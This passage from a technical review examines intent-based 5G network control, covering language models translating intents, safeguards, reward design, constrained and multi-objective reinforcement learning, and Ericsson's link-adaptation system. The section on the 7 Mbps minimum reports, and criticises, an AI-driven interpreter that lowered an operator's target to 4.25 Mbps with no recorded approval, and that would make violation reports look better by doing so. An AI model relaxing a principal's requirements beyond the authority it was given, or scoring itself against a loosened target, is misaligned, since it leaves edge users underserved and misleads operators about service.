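In a simulation with nine cells and 20 phones, A1GENT raised the 10th percentile of download speed during the emergency from 0.280 Mbps under a standard handover rule to 0.336 Mbps. The 90th percentile fell from 2.23 to 1.08 Mbps. The instruction "protect vulnerable users" does not specify how much speed the operator was willing to take from other users, and whether the result is good depends on that. Li, Xu and colleagues do not report translation accuracy, so the gain could come from good translation or from having three extra xApps.

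### ALLSTaR: from an intent to scheduler code

A language model can also write the control software. ALLSTaR, a 2025 system by Elkael and colleagues, generates schedulers from intents and technical documents and installs them as dApps. Li, Wang and colleagues list it among systems that ran on real radio equipment with two to five phones, and report that its developers measured the code's execution time against a 400-microsecond limit.

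Generated code has no template fields to compare with the operator's sentence. The nearest equivalent to checking a template's format is checking that the code compiles and finishes in time, but a scheduler can pass both checks and still starve one user of resource blocks. Testing has to show how it shares the blocks under different kinds of traffic. A test with a handful of phones can expose gross faults, but it is weak evidence of how the scheduler will perform in a crowded cell.

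### What the safeguards catch

| Safeguard | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Format check | Missing fields, values outside the permitted list | A permitted value the operator did not mean |
| Domain rules | A minimum error rate, an implausible threshold | A dropped constraint, a wrong percentile |
| Validation against network state | A goal the network cannot afford at that time | A mistranslation that looks harmless |
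| Limits on actions | Extreme, frequent or far-reaching changes | Small steps towards the wrong goal |
| Confirmation by a person | A template that differs from what they meant | Wishes they forgot, details they overlook |

An intent can pass format and domain checks and still have serious gaps. *Intent-Based Network for RAN Management with Large Language Models* (Bimo, Canaveras Galdon and colleagues, 2025) started from a structured intent based on the 3GPP format, so there was no sentence to interpret. The intent set a target for energy efficiency of more than 800,000 bits per joule in one cell. In a simulator with 18 stationary users, a language model cut transmit power from about 30 to 11 dBm, roughly an eightieth of its starting value, and efficiency rose by about 4%. The intent had no target for coverage or speed, and the paper reports neither. One of its tables also gives the efficiency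 in kilowatt-hours, an error that a unit check would catch.

Whether a policy is allowed also depends on who sent the intent. Li, Wang and colleagues counted policies that affected another customer's traffic or claimed a priority the sender had no right to. These made up at most 1% of any model's policies on the 57-cell tables. A lookup of customers' permissions could block them without interpreting the sentence.

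**Validation against network state.** A request to raise energy efficiency by 30% may be reasonable at night and harmful at peak hours. Habib, Iturria-Rivera and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Power of LLMs, Informers and Decision Transformers*, forecast traffic load, power use and packet loss, and block an intent if they expect service to fall short of its requirements. For a measure where higher is better, the shortfall is

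max(0, required value − achieved value),

and any shortfall is a reason to refuse. In simulation, the method identified harmful intents with an average accuracy of 88%. The cost of the remaining errors depends on their direction, because wrongly refusing an energy intent wastes some electricity, while wrongly accepting one degrades service. This check would probably accept the mistaken 95th-percentile constraint on a quiet night, since that constraint asks very little of the network.

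**Limits on actions.** *Agentic AI-RAN* (He, Luo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gate that every action must pass. The gate sets upper limits on the predicted risk of an SLA breach, the uncertainty, the computing used, the number of cells affected and the rate of recent changes. It also requires the action to be consistent with its explanation. The system can try actions in a digital twin first and undo those that go wrong. These measures limit the damage from a bad translation but don't detect the mistake.

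**Confirmation by a person.** Only the operator knows what the sentence was supposed to mean. Li, Xu and colleagues mention Dual-MCP, a 2025 demonstration that keeps a person involved while a language model plans changes to the network. The accuracy tests by Ericsson and by Li, Wang and colleagues left this step out, so they do not measure how many errors an operator would notice. A missing constraint is fairly easy to spot, but "p95" in place of "p5" is not. Showing the operator a plain sentence such as "the fastest 5% of users get at least 5 Mbps" would help expose that error. Fixed code should generate the sentence from the template, because a language model might paraphrase the original request instead.

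Even a template that the operator has confirmed can change later. In Ericsson's design, a monitor tracks how often recent measurements miss a threshold. If this happens too often, a second language model recommends raising the threshold, lowering it or leaving it alone. For a reduction, fixed code calculates the step as

step = g·max(0, (b − y) − d),

where b is the threshold, y the recent average, d a margin to ignore and g a gain. In an example from Demirel and colleagues, 60% of measurements missed a 7.00 Mbps minimum and the average was 6.92. The code lowered the minimum to 6.92, which was what the network was already delivering on average. Further rules cap the size and number of such changes and set a lowest permitted value, and the template keeps a log.

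The system made a larger change in the November article by Demirel and colleagues. The operator wanted streaming users to get at least 7 Mbps "when possible", and the system lowered the minimum to 4.25 Mbps after repeated misses. Total cell throughput rose by 7.0% in the simulation. Demirel and colleagues propose that a template should state which requirements the software may relax, under what conditions and how far. An operator who would not accept 4.25 Mbps could then rule it out in advance.

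## From targets to rewards and constraints

An optimization template like Ericsson's contains one objective and a list of limits, but a reinforcement learning controller learns from a single number after each decision. An engineer therefore has to build the limits into that number or handle them with a separate mechanism. The choice affects how often the controller may break a limit and which users bear the consequences.

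### Putting a price on slow downloads

Nagib, Abou-zeid and Hassanein (2022), in *Toward Safe and Accelerated Deep Reinforcement Learning for Next-Generation Wireless Networks*, note that rewards for radio control are often weighted sums of KPIs:

r = w₁·k₁ + w₂·k₂ + …,

where each k is a KPI and each w sets how much it counts. For the overnight energy intent, a simple version is

r = s − w·v,

where s is the percentage of energy saved and v is the percentage of users below 5 Mbps. Suppose that putting a carrier (one of a cell's frequency bands) to sleep saves 30% of the energy and leaves 10% of users below 5 Mbps. Keeping it awake saves nothing and leaves 2% below. Sleeping earns 30 − 10w and staying awake earns −2w, so the controller puts the carrier to sleep whenever w is under 3.75.

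The intent allows at most 5% of users to fall below 5 Mbps, so the carrier should stay awake, and a weight of 4 achieves this. But if new equipment raises the saving to 40%, the threshold rises to 5, and the controller puts the carrier to sleep even though this still leaves 10% of users below 5 Mbps. The same weight can also fail at another site where sleeping saves 30% but leaves 9% of users slow. The threshold there is 30/7, or about 4.3, so the controller again chooses sleep. Because the formula doesn't include the 5% limit, someone would have to recalculate the weight for every site and every change in the saving.

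### What PandORA's comparison found

Weights also have to reconcile different units. *PandORA* (2024) presents a tool for building learned xApps and compares 23 of them on the Colosseum emulator. Most of the tests used one base station and six phones, two in each of three slices. The xApps divide 50 resource blocks among the slices, choose a scheduling rule for each slice, or do both. Their reward is

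R = Σₜ γᵗ·(72.04·T + 0.229·M − 0.00005·Q),

where T is broadband throughput in Mbps, M is the number of packets sent to machines such as sensors, and Q is the number of bytes waiting in the delay-sensitive slice's queue.

The team calculated an alternative set of weights by dividing a chosen priority for each KPI by that KPI's largest recorded value. The priorities were 1,000 for broadband, 456 for machines and 1 for the delay-sensitive slice. The longest recorded queue, 20,186 bytes, therefore lowers the controller's reward by about one point, which an extra 0.014 Mbps of broadband throughput would offset. The delay-sensitive slice still had an empty median queue in nearly every test, but its users received at most 89 kilobits per second of traffic. The tests therefore provide little evidence of what would happen if that slice needed many more resource blocks.

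The table gives median results for some of the xApps. "Raised" means that the machine weight was 1.5 instead of 0.229.

| Controls | γ | Machine weight | Reports / actions every | Broadband (Mbps) | Machine packets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares and scheduling | 0.5 | Default | 1 s / 250 ms | 4.168 | 16 |
| Shares and scheduling | 0.5 | Raised | 1 s / 250 ms | 4.208 | 21 |
| Shares and scheduling | 0.5 | Default | 250 ms / 250 ms | 4.140 | 25 |
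| Shares only | 0.5 | Default | 1 s / 250 ms | 4.114 | 26 |
| Shares only | 0.99 | Default | 1 s / 250 ms | 3.636 | 37 |
| Scheduling only | 0.99 | Default | 1 s / 250 ms | 2.125 | 25 |
| Scheduling only | 0.99 | Default | 100 ms / 100 ms | 4.028 | 23 |

Broadband and machine traffic compete for the same blocks, and the xApps that did best for one often did badly for the other. With the default weights, changing the discount factor, the permitted actions or the timing affected the results at least as much as raising the reward's weight on machine traffic did. Faster control did not consistently help. The scheduling-only xApp's throughput fell slightly to 2.02 Mbps when reports arrived every 250 milliseconds, then almost doubled at 100 milliseconds.

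Raising the machine weight improved both measures, although it should have favoured one slice over the other. On these medians, the xApp trained with the raised weight scores about 308 points under the *default* weights, while the one trained with the default weights scores 304. The xApp trained with the default weights had evidently not found the best policy for its own reward, so part of the difference probably comes from training and not from the weights.

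*PandORA* also tests a reward based on the share of requested resource blocks that each slice receives, with a weight of 1 for every slice. Machine packets rose from 16 to 22 but broadband throughput fell, so equal weights still favoured some users, in this case those who requested little.

### Penalties that start at the limit

The 5% limit can enter the reward directly if the penalty applies only to the excess:

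r = s − w·max(0, v − 5).

Staying awake now gives a reward of zero, and sleeping gives 30 − 5w. The threshold for w becomes 6, or 8 if the saving rises to 40%, so the weight must still change with the saving.

A flat penalty P for any breach avoids this. No saving can exceed 100%, so a P above 100 keeps the carrier on whenever that would meet the limit, provided each decision affects only its own interval. But if a football match runs late and 6% of users are slow even with every carrier on, the penalty applies whatever the controller does. Putting the carrier to sleep then increases the reward by the energy saving, even if it leaves 40% of users slow.

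*A DRL-Driven Optimization of RAN Slice Resource Partitioning for V2X SLA Compliance* (Martínez, de-la-Bandera and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems with a reward in two branches. Its controller divides a cell's resource blocks among two services for vehicles and two for broadband. If both vehicle services meet their delay limits, the reward rises with broadband speed and falls with the number of reserved blocks left unused. If either misses its limit, the reward is instead a penalty that grows with the delay and the share of discarded packets. The penalty is at least 40 points, while broadband speed can add at most 5.2, so better broadband cannot make up for late packets.

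In simulation, the team tested a limit of 6 milliseconds for 99.99% of packets. They started with too few blocks for vehicles, and 99.84% of packets in the busier vehicle service were late. The controller reallocated the blocks, and after a transition period 0.005% were late. In another test, it took surplus blocks from the vehicle services without breaking their limits.

In that second test, the lighter broadband service ended far below its expected 2.24 Mbps. The reward may explain why. It weights each broadband service by its own expected speed divided by the other's, so the lighter service gets a weight of 2.24/11.2 = 0.2 and the heavier one gets 11.2/2.24 = 5. Martínez and colleagues chose this weighting to keep the controller from favouring the service that is easier to satisfy, but it makes the heavier service count 25 times as much. Neither broadband service has a guaranteed minimum.

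### A limit on the average

Constrained reinforcement learning keeps the limit separate from the reward. The task is to

maximise J_r subject to J_c ≤ ζ,

where J_r is the expected total reward, J_c the expected total of some cost, and ζ the budget for that cost. The operator states a limit and no longer has to choose a price.

For the overnight intent, an engineer might maximise the average saving while keeping the average share of slow users at or below 5%. If the carrier sleeps in a fraction p of the intervals, the average share is 10p + 2(1 − p) percent, which reaches 5% at p = 0.375. The controller can therefore save 11.25% of the energy overall. But in every interval when the carrier sleeps, 10% of users are slow, twice what the intent allows, and the average stays at 5% only because the share is 2% in the other intervals. The sleep intervals can be consecutive, so in a five-hour night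 the carrier could sleep from midnight until about 1:52.

Other definitions of the cost give different results. If the cost counts failed one-minute periods and the budget is 5% of them, the carrier can sleep for 15 of the night's 300 minutes. If the cost is the amount by which the share of users below 5 Mbps exceeds 5%, and the budget is zero, the carrier cannot sleep at all. All three are reasonable readings of "at least 95% of users get 5 Mbps", and the 3GPP format does not specify which one applies.

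The usual way to train under such a limit is to let software adjust the price. It combines the reward and the cost into

L = J_r − λ·(J_c − ζ),

where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, plays the part of the weight w. After each round of training, the software updates it:

λ ← max(0, λ + η·(J_c − ζ)),

where η is a small step size. A breach of the budget raises the price, and spare room in the budget lowers it.

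In the overnight example, λ starts at 0 and the carrier always sleeps. The average share of slow users is 5 points over the limit, so λ rises by 5η per round. Once λ passes 3.75, the carrier stays awake, the share drops to 3 points under the limit, and λ falls by 3η per round. λ then hovers around 3.75, with the carrier asleep in three rounds out of eight. If the saving rises to 40% and training continues, λ climbs to 5 without anyone retuning it.

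When training ends, however, the engineers keep only one of the policies it alternated between. In the example, that could be one that always sleeps or one that never does. A policy that chooses at random could achieve the right mix, but at λ = 3.75 both actions score the same, so the objective does not favour that mix. Real controllers can observe the traffic load and learn to sleep only at quiet times, which reduces the problem.

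Kumar (2026), in *SLA-Safe Energy Control for AI-Native NG-RAN Using Stability-Aware Constrained PPO*, applies the method to cell sleep, with separate multipliers for SLA violations, excess delay and missing throughput. The reward is

r = −α·E + β·U − κ·C,

where E is energy use, U is a measure of service quality, and C is the number of cells that have just changed mode. The last term discourages the controller from switching cells on and off repeatedly. Each of seven simulated cells can be active, in light sleep (60% of the energy, 70% of the capacity) or in deep sleep (30% and 35%).

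Compared with leaving every cell on, the controller saved 41.4% of the energy under ordinary traffic, 10.5% under heavy traffic and 22.9% under a heavy traffic pattern it had not been trained on. It caused no SLA violations in either heavy scenario. Kumar defines a throughput violation relative to the always-on network, so users who would have slow service even with every cell on do not count as violations. The service measures are total throughput and average delay, so a small group of badly served users could also go unnoticed.

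Other designs use multipliers for other limits. In *SliceFed* (2026), each base station adjusts three multipliers as it learns, one each for interference with neighbouring cells, the delay of urgent traffic, and the resources available.

### SafeSlice and limits on every interval

Nagib, Abou-Zeid and Hassanein (2025), in *SafeSlice*, distinguish between a limit on average latency over a long period and a limit that applies to every decision. Their controller divides a simulated base station's capacity among video, voice and virtual reality gaming every 100 milliseconds. Half of the reward is for leaving capacity unused. The other half is for low latency, with each slice's score following an S-shaped curve:

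score = 1 / (1 + exp(c₁·(l − c₂))),

where l is the slice's average latency, c₂ the acceptable latency and c₁ the steepness of the curve. With c₂ = 10 milliseconds and, for illustration, c₁ = 1, the score is 0.88 at 8 milliseconds, 0.5 at 10 and 0.12 at 12. The controller therefore starts losing points before it reaches the limit. Well beyond the limit the curve is flat, so 20 and 50 milliseconds both score almost zero. Once a slice is hopelessly late, the reward gives the controller little reason to help it.

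To enforce the limit that applies to every decision, a separate model predicts the gaming latency that a proposed division of capacity would cause. If the predicted latency is too high, the system substitutes the closest division predicted to meet the limit. Nagib's team trained the controllers with a 10-millisecond limit on gaming latency, then tested them with familiar and unfamiliar traffic and with limits of 10 and 5 milliseconds.

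One of the comparison controllers had the same reward but no such substitution. It exceeded the long-term latency limit in all four kinds of test, so the reward alone was not enough. Another used a Lagrange multiplier and performed well only in conditions similar to its training. SafeSlice stayed within the long-term limit and used slightly less capacity than the Lagrangian controller, though more than the one without substitution.

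Nagib and colleagues report that SafeSlice cut violations of the per-decision limit by up to 93.24%, average latency by up to 83.23% and resource use by up to 22.13%. These are the best results across several comparisons, and the remaining violation rate depends on how often the comparison controller broke the limit. If it did so in half of all intervals, a 93.24% cut would leave violations in 3.4% of them. The latency predictor's typical error was 4.42 milliseconds, nearly as large as the stricter limit, and SafeSlice did worse under that limit.

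Even if the slice always met its latency target, some users would be unprotected, because latency is averaged across the slice and one player can have long delays while the average stays within the target.

### Costs that focus on the worst cases

A risk-sensitive objective gives extra weight to bad outcomes. A common measure is conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average cost over the worst share q of cases:

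CVaR_q(X) = min over z of { z + E[max(0, X − z)] / q }.

Here X is the cost, and the best z is the level at which the worst cases begin. An engineer can subtract this from the reward, as in

maximise J_r − β·CVaR_q(X),

or set a limit on it. If q is 100%, CVaR is the ordinary average.

If the overnight intent requires the share of slow users to average at most 5% over the *worst tenth* of intervals, the carrier can sleep in 37.5% of that tenth. That is 3.75% of the night, or about 11 minutes instead of 112. A smaller q allows even less sleep but makes training harder, because the controller has fewer bad cases to learn from.

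The choice of cases matters as much as q. *Risk-Aware Safe Hierarchical Learning for Robust eMBB-URLLC Resource Allocation in O-RAN* (Hussain, Gurer and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier work applied CVaR to the total broadband rate or to the controller's overall return. Neither protects individual users. In the overnight example, a limit on the worst intervals still lets the carrier sleep for 11 minutes every night, and the same users at the cell edge could lose service each time.

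Hussain's team, which includes engineers from the operator Turkcell, applies CVaR to users instead. For urgent traffic, the objective emphasises the users who miss the most deadlines, and for broadband it penalises severe shortfalls across both time and users. Of the systems tested at normal load, only theirs met both the deadline target and the minimum rate for the worst-served broadband user on average. It missed 64% fewer deadlines than the best alternative. The system also predicts traffic cautiously and corrects allocations before they take effect, so the risk measure may account for only part of the gain.

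### Discounted training and the long-run average

All these objectives add up rewards or costs over time, and the discount factor γ determines how far ahead the controller looks. Operators usually have no reason to value tonight's first hour above its last. Yang, Yang and Shen (2025), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Wireless Radio Resource Management*, contrast the discounted total that controllers normally maximise with the long-run average that operators typically care about,

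lim (T → ∞) (1/T)·Σₜ r(t).

With a discount factor of γ = 0.95, a reward 50 steps ahead counts for about 8% of its value. How far ahead that is in time depends on the length of a step. Kumar's controller decides once a second and trains with γ = 0.99, although its formal objective is an undiscounted sum. At 4:55 a.m., such a controller would give the traffic at 5 a.m. about 5% of the weight it gives the current second. If a cell took several minutes to wake, the controller would have little incentive to wake it early.

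To measure the effect of the discount factor γ, Yang and colleagues simulated a network with three slices and a reward equal to throughput minus four times the share of late packets. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 increased the total reward over 200 steps by about half, from 10.53 to 15.67. Setting γ to 1 worked at first but later made training unstable, because the sum of future rewards no longer has a natural bound.

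Average-reward learning avoids this by estimating the average reward per step, ρ, and judging each decision against it. Ordinary training corrects its value estimates V with the error

δ = r + γ·V(next state) − V(current state),

while the average-reward version uses

δ = r − ρ + V(next state) − V(current state).

A decision gets credit for whatever it adds above the average, however late the benefit arrives. In the simulation, this method beat ordinary training with γ = 0.99 by 15%. It adds a learning rate for ρ that needs careful tuning.

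In *PandORA*, however, the xApp that controlled only slice shares had a higher median score on its own reward function with γ = 0.5 than with γ = 0.99. Its decisions may have had few lasting effects, in which case giving more weight to distant rewards adds noise to training without much benefit. A long-run average also suits some goals, such as reducing an electricity bill, better than a promise about every minute, because good service later does not make up for a period that broke the promise.

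### Rewards written by language models

Designing a reward takes expertise, and operators may want a new one for each intent. *Tutorial on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Wireless Networks* (Cai, Fu and colleagues, 2025) lists reward design as one of four roles for language models in radio control. In *LLM-Driven Reward Design for Intelligent RAN Slice Scheduling in Open RAN*, Sousa, Morte and colleagues tried using GPT-5.2 to design rewards.

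The model first determines whether a request is only to meet every slice's requirement or also to give spare capacity to a favoured slice. It then extracts the required speeds, identifies the favoured slice if there is one, and writes the reward as a short Python function. An xApp uses this function to train a controller. The test network was a simulated base station with 11 phones in three slices, which required 30, 15 and 5 Mbps.

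For a request simply to meet these requirements, the model produced

r = Σ min(0, (throughput − requirement) / (B·requirement)),

summed over the slices, where B is a constant that keeps the numbers small. Speed above the requirement earns nothing, so a surplus in one slice cannot hide a shortfall in another. The other request was to hold the first two slices at their requirements, "without exceeding or falling below them", and make the third as fast as possible.

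In both simulations, each slice's moving average stayed above its requirement. Brief shortfalls still occurred but became rarer during training, and the third slice received more capacity when the request favoured it. Sousa and colleagues left a comparison with hand-written rewards to future work. The two functions also match formulas the paper gives for its two cases, so the experiment is weak evidence that the model could handle a different kind of request.

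Their process goes straight from generating a function to training with it. A more careful process would generate several candidates and screen them before spending time on training. The quickest screen is to run the code. The function printed for the first request would fail, because it lacks a closing bracket and loops over a list of numbers instead of the list's length. The experiment ran, so these are probably errors made in preparing the paper, but an automatic check would catch them.

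Another check is to have the operator rank a few possible outcomes and see whether the function ranks them the same way. For the second request, an operator would prefer speeds of 30, 15 and 15 Mbps to speeds of 25, 15 and 20, which leave the first slice 5 Mbps short. If B is 100 Mbps, the generated function reverses this order, giving 0.010 to the first outcome and 0.015 to the second. For small differences, both the bonus for the favoured slice and the penalty for a shortfall grow with the square of the difference, so a large bonus can outweigh a moderate shortfall even though the function triples the penalty. The penalty for *exceeding* a requirement would start only at 200 Mbps above it, so it would never apply. With B = 1 Mbps, the same function ranks the two outcomes correctly, so whether the reward matches the request depends on a constant that the operator never mentioned.

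Candidate rewards that pass these screens still need a trial in simulation. Engineers should compare the resulting controllers on the operator's own KPIs, because scores from rewards with different scales aren't comparable. They should also train each candidate several times, since two runs with the same reward can produce noticeably different controllers.

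## Controllers whose priorities can change while they run

A controller trained by reinforcement learning uses its reward only during training, to set parameters that stay fixed while it runs. An operator whose priorities change therefore needs a new reward and a new round of training. Ericsson's *Accelerating reinforcement learning for intent-based RAN optimization* describes this problem in an emulated 5G network, where changing the intent makes the old policy invalid and training has to restart.

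Engineers can partly avoid the delay by training policies in advance. Ericsson trained two policies on stored data from its emulator, one for the intent that applied when the data was collected and one for a different intent. Each policy performed better than the other under the intent it was trained for. But someone has to guess which intents operators will want, and one cell often serves several kinds of traffic at once.

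Link adaptation shows the difficulty. The controller in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Radio Access Networks* earns

S after an ACK, and −α·n after a NACK,

where S is the data delivered per unit of radio resource over all attempts so far, n is the attempt number, and α sets the penalty for failure. A low α suits video streaming and a high one suits traffic that must arrive reliably, so serving both takes two trained models. In their February preprint, Demirel and colleagues argue that switching between models is impractical here, because the base station has only a few hundred microseconds to compute decisions for all its users.

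### A reward with several parts

Multi-objective reinforcement learning keeps the objectives separate during training. Ericsson's newer link adaptation controller receives two rewards for each transmission:

r₁ = B / N if the phone decodes the block, and 0 otherwise,

r₂ = −C / N in either case,

where B is the number of bits in the block, C the radio resources this attempt used, and N the most the cell has available. A preference vector (ω, 1 − ω), with ω between 0 and 1, states how much each reward counts. If R₁ and R₂ are the expected totals over a packet's lifetime, the *scalarised value* of a policy is

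ω·R₁ + (1 − ω)·R₂.

The following made-up example compares three policies on one link.

| Policy | R₁ (data) | R₂ (cost) | Value at ω = 0.2 | Value at ω = 0.4 | Value at ω = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 2.0 | −1.0 | −0.40 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Intermediate | 3.5 | −2.2 | −1.06 | 0.08 | 1.22 |
| Bold | 5.0 | −3.0 | −1.40 | 0.20 | 1.80 |

All three policies are on the *Pareto frontier*, the set of policies that no other policy can beat on one objective without doing worse on another. The cautious policy has the highest value when ω is below 0.4, and the bold one does when ω is above 0.4.

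No weight gives the intermediate policy the highest value. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) describes this as a fundamental weakness of weighted sums, which cannot find solutions where the frontier curves inwards. Alternating between the cautious and bold policies would deliver the same 3.5 units of data at an average cost of only 2.0, but that doesn't help an operator who needs every packet to cost less than 2.5. Some preferences, such as fairness between users, may also need a formula other than a weighted sum.

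### One policy for every preference

Earlier methods often trained a separate policy for each trade-off. *GraphAllocBench* (2026) describes a preference-conditioned policy, which instead takes the preference, ω, as an input. The operator's software can then change ω between decisions to make the same neural network behave differently.

Ericsson's training method builds on envelope Q-learning, which Yang, Sun and Narasimhan (2019), in *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation*, introduced and tested on games and a dialogue task. For each action, the network estimates a vector of future totals instead of a single number. One update works as follows:

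1. Take a stored experience, consisting of a state, an action, the rewards that followed and the next state, and choose a preference ω to train.
2. For the next state, collect the network's estimates for every action under a range of preferences, not only under ω.
3. Calculate the scalarised value of each estimate using ω, and keep the vector with the highest value.
4. Multiply that vector by the discount factor γ, add the rewards, and move the original estimate for ω towards the result.

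Suppose ω is 0.4 and the first attempt has just failed, with rewards (0, −1). The network's best estimate for the next state under ω = 0.4 is (2, −1), which is worth 0.2. Training for ω = 0.8 has also produced an estimate of (4, −2) for one action, which is worth 0.4 at the current preference. The envelope update uses this better vector and, with γ = 1, sets a target of (4, −3). An update limited to estimates made under ω = 0.4 would have used (2, −1) instead.

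An experience doesn't depend on the preference used to judge it, so the controller can learn from each one under many preferences. Ericsson's system pairs each of 512 experiences with 128 preferences, which gives 65,536 training examples per step. Forty parallel programs each explore a different part of the preference range, using simulations spread over 560 processor cores.

The method provably converges when a table stores every estimate exactly. The proof does not cover a neural network, which only approximates the frontier, so engineers still need to check how the network performs at the preferences they intend to use.

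### Ericsson's three-part system

Operators ask for a speed or an error rate rather than a value of ω, and the February preprint by Demirel and colleagues shows that the relationship between ω and performance is not simple. In a simulation with ten streaming users in three cells, throughput peaked at ω ≈ 0.34 and spectral efficiency (data delivered per unit of spectrum) at about 0.5. The best values also depend on radio conditions and on what other services in the cell are doing. Ericsson therefore places two slower programs above the controller.

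| Part | What it sets | How often | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreter | Targets in the optimization template | Seconds or longer, after repeated violations | Language models and fixed code |
| Optimizer | A preference for each service | Every 0.5 to 1 second | Bayesian optimization |
| Controller | The MCS for each transmission | Every millisecond or faster | Multi-objective reinforcement learning |

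Suppose an operator wants the highest total throughput from a cell while critical traffic gets 99.99% reliability. The optimizer has to choose two weights, ω_rel for the critical traffic and ω_mbb for streaming, without a formula that links them to the results. Bayesian optimization finds good values from a small number of trials. The optimizer tries a pair of weights, measures throughput and reliability, and fits a statistical model to the results. For every untried pair, this model gives a prediction and an estimate of its own uncertainty. The optimizer then picks the pair that scores highest on roughly

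expected improvement in throughput × probability of meeting every limit.

A pair whose performance is uncertain can score well because it might turn out much better than the current best. The cycle repeats after each trial, using only the latest 60 measurements so that those taken under old radio conditions are discarded.

This search experiments on the users it serves, so a poor guess can cause them to lose packets until the next update. To limit this, Ericsson restricts each new trial to a *trust region* around the best pair found so far. The region grows after repeated successes and shrinks after failures. In a simulation with a 10% BLER limit for each user, the restriction reduced violations of that limit and improved throughput. The settings still include 20 preset starting trials, which would take 20 seconds at one trial per second.

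### Reliability and block errors are different measurements

In the simulation of critical traffic and streaming, the optimizer selected ω_rel ≈ 0, which makes the controller very cautious, and ω_mbb ≈ 0.45. In their November article, Demirel and colleagues compare the result with standard 5G link adaptation and the single-reward controller, each set up in two ways. The figures come from 100 simulation runs.

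| System | Tuned for | Median BLER, critical traffic | 90th-percentile BLER, critical traffic | Median streaming speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ericsson's three-part system | Both services | 0.39% | 1.79% | 23.21 Mbps |
| Standard, 1% BLER target | Reliability | 0.91% | 2.82% | 13.38 Mbps |
| Single reward, α = 2 | Reliability | 6.29% | 9.08% | 21.75 Mbps |
| Standard, 10% BLER target | Speed | 9.36% | 11.10% | 19.40 Mbps |
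| Single reward, α = 0.5 | Speed | 12.86% | 17.26% | 23.01 Mbps |

One model with adjustable priorities had fewer block errors than either system tuned for reliability, and it matched the streaming speed of a model trained for speed. It was also about 20% faster than standard link adaptation with the usual 10% block error rate target.

The block error rates (BLER) do not measure how well each system met the 99.99% reliability target. The article defines reliability as the share of packets correctly received over one second, but its BLER targets apply only to the first attempt to send a block. If the measured BLER does too, 0.39% means that 39 in 10,000 first attempts fail, while the reliability target allows one lost packet in 10,000. These figures are compatible because the base station can resend a failed block up to four times.

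The baselines might therefore have met the target too. If failures were independent, a BLER of 0.91% would produce two in a row 0.008% of the time, which is below the permitted 0.01%, and a BLER of 6.29% would produce four in a row 0.0016% of the time. Real failures cluster when the signal fades, so the actual loss rates would be higher. Retransmissions also take time, so a low BLER helps urgent traffic even when every packet eventually arrives.

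The results also depend on the baselines' settings. The standard method met its 1% BLER target, with a BLER of 0.91%. A stricter target would probably have reduced errors further but also reduced speed somewhat. A larger α might have done the same for the single-reward controller. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence that one model can serve two services well than that the older methods cannot be made reliable.

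The February preprint reports that in a two-minute run, reliability exceeded 99.99%, the level the operator had asked the network to guarantee, for 94% of the time. It fell short for about seven seconds in total, and the few lost packets came during isolated deep fades.

How serious this is depends on the averaging period. If the critical service sends 1,000 packets a second and reliability is measured every second, a single loss lowers it to 99.9%, so a 99.99% target permits no losses. Over the whole two minutes, losing one packet in each of the seven bad seconds gives a reliability of 99.994%, which meets the target, while losing ten in each gives about 99.94%, which does not. Short measurement periods also make the optimizer's task harder, because it cannot tell from one second without losses whether a setting is 99.99% reliable or slightly worse.

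### Who lowered the 7 Mbps minimum?

Changing ω only moves the controller between trade-offs that the network can achieve, so when the network cannot meet a target, the interpreter changes the target. In the November article, it lowered the operator's "when possible" minimum for streaming users from 7 to 4.25 Mbps, and cell throughput was 7.0% higher than in a simulation that kept the original minimum.

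The operator gave the software some discretion but did not specify how much. It also did not specify whether "possible" meant what the network could deliver to a user or what it could deliver without slowing others down. The revised template printed in the article does not clarify this. It lists the same intent-handling software inside the RAN as the template's origin, its owner and the author of the revision. The record does not show that the operator or a customer approved 4.25 Mbps.

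The printed template also lacks the limits on relaxation that Demirel and colleagues themselves propose, but its objective block is empty, so it is evidently abridged.

The February preprint's interpreter limited each change to 0.08 Mbps and kept the minimum between 5.00 and 9.00 Mbps. A "lifetime" budget capped total changes at 0.40 Mbps, which would keep a 7.00 Mbps minimum at or above 6.60 Mbps. However, the published algorithm resets the budget whenever a new alert begins, so five alerts could bring the minimum down to 5.00 Mbps. The later figure of 4.25 Mbps is below the permitted range, so the November simulation must have used looser limits.

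In the February design, these limits are interpreter settings, and the template has no field for them. An operator could read and approve the whole template without learning how far the software might lower the minimum.

The algorithm also has no reliable way to restore the original target. It changes the minimum only during an alert, which starts when more than 55% of recent measurements miss the minimum and ends when the share falls below 45%. If radio conditions improve after a reduction, the misses stop and the alert ends, so the lower minimum stays in place even if the network could now deliver 7 Mbps. A simple fix would be to store the original value and periodically test whether the network can meet it again.

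Lowering the minimum also makes performance reports look better. The preprint proposes to evaluate the interpreter partly by how much it reduces the share of measurements that violate the target. A measurement of 5 Mbps violates a minimum of 7 Mbps but not one of 4.25 Mbps, so lowering the minimum can improve this score even if the user's service stays the same. Reports to the operator should therefore keep counting violations of the minimum originally promised.

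According to the preprint, the extra throughput comes from shifting resources away from users with poor signals. A strict minimum makes the network give these users a large share of its resources, though they may still not reach 7 Mbps. After the minimum drops, some of those resources go to users with better signals, who get more data out of them. In an earlier simulation in the preprint, this shift produced a 4.79% gain.

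The gain in total throughput does not show how much the weaker users lose. In a hypothetical cell, eight users get 11 Mbps each and two at the edge get 6 Mbps each, for a total of 100 Mbps. If the edge users drop to 4.25 Mbps each and the others rise to about 12.3 Mbps, the total is 107 Mbps, the same 7% gain, but the edge users have lost 29% of their speed while the others have gained 12%. In practice the loss may be smaller, because the controller also chooses more cautious settings for users with weak signals, so fewer of their transmissions fail. Whether the trade-off is acceptable depends on what the edge users were promised. An operator that has sold them 7 Mbps may owe them compensation however well the cell performs overall.

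### Choosing among existing controllers

An operator that already has several controllers can switch between them instead of training one that adapts. In *Objective-Aware Policy Orchestration for O-RAN Service Provisioning*, Racedo, Jaumard and colleagues (2026) tested this in simulation on finding routes and compute capacity for service requests, a slower task than link adaptation. They used four existing policies. Three aimed for the shortest path, the lowest latency and the lowest energy use respectively, and the fourth was trained by reinforcement learning.

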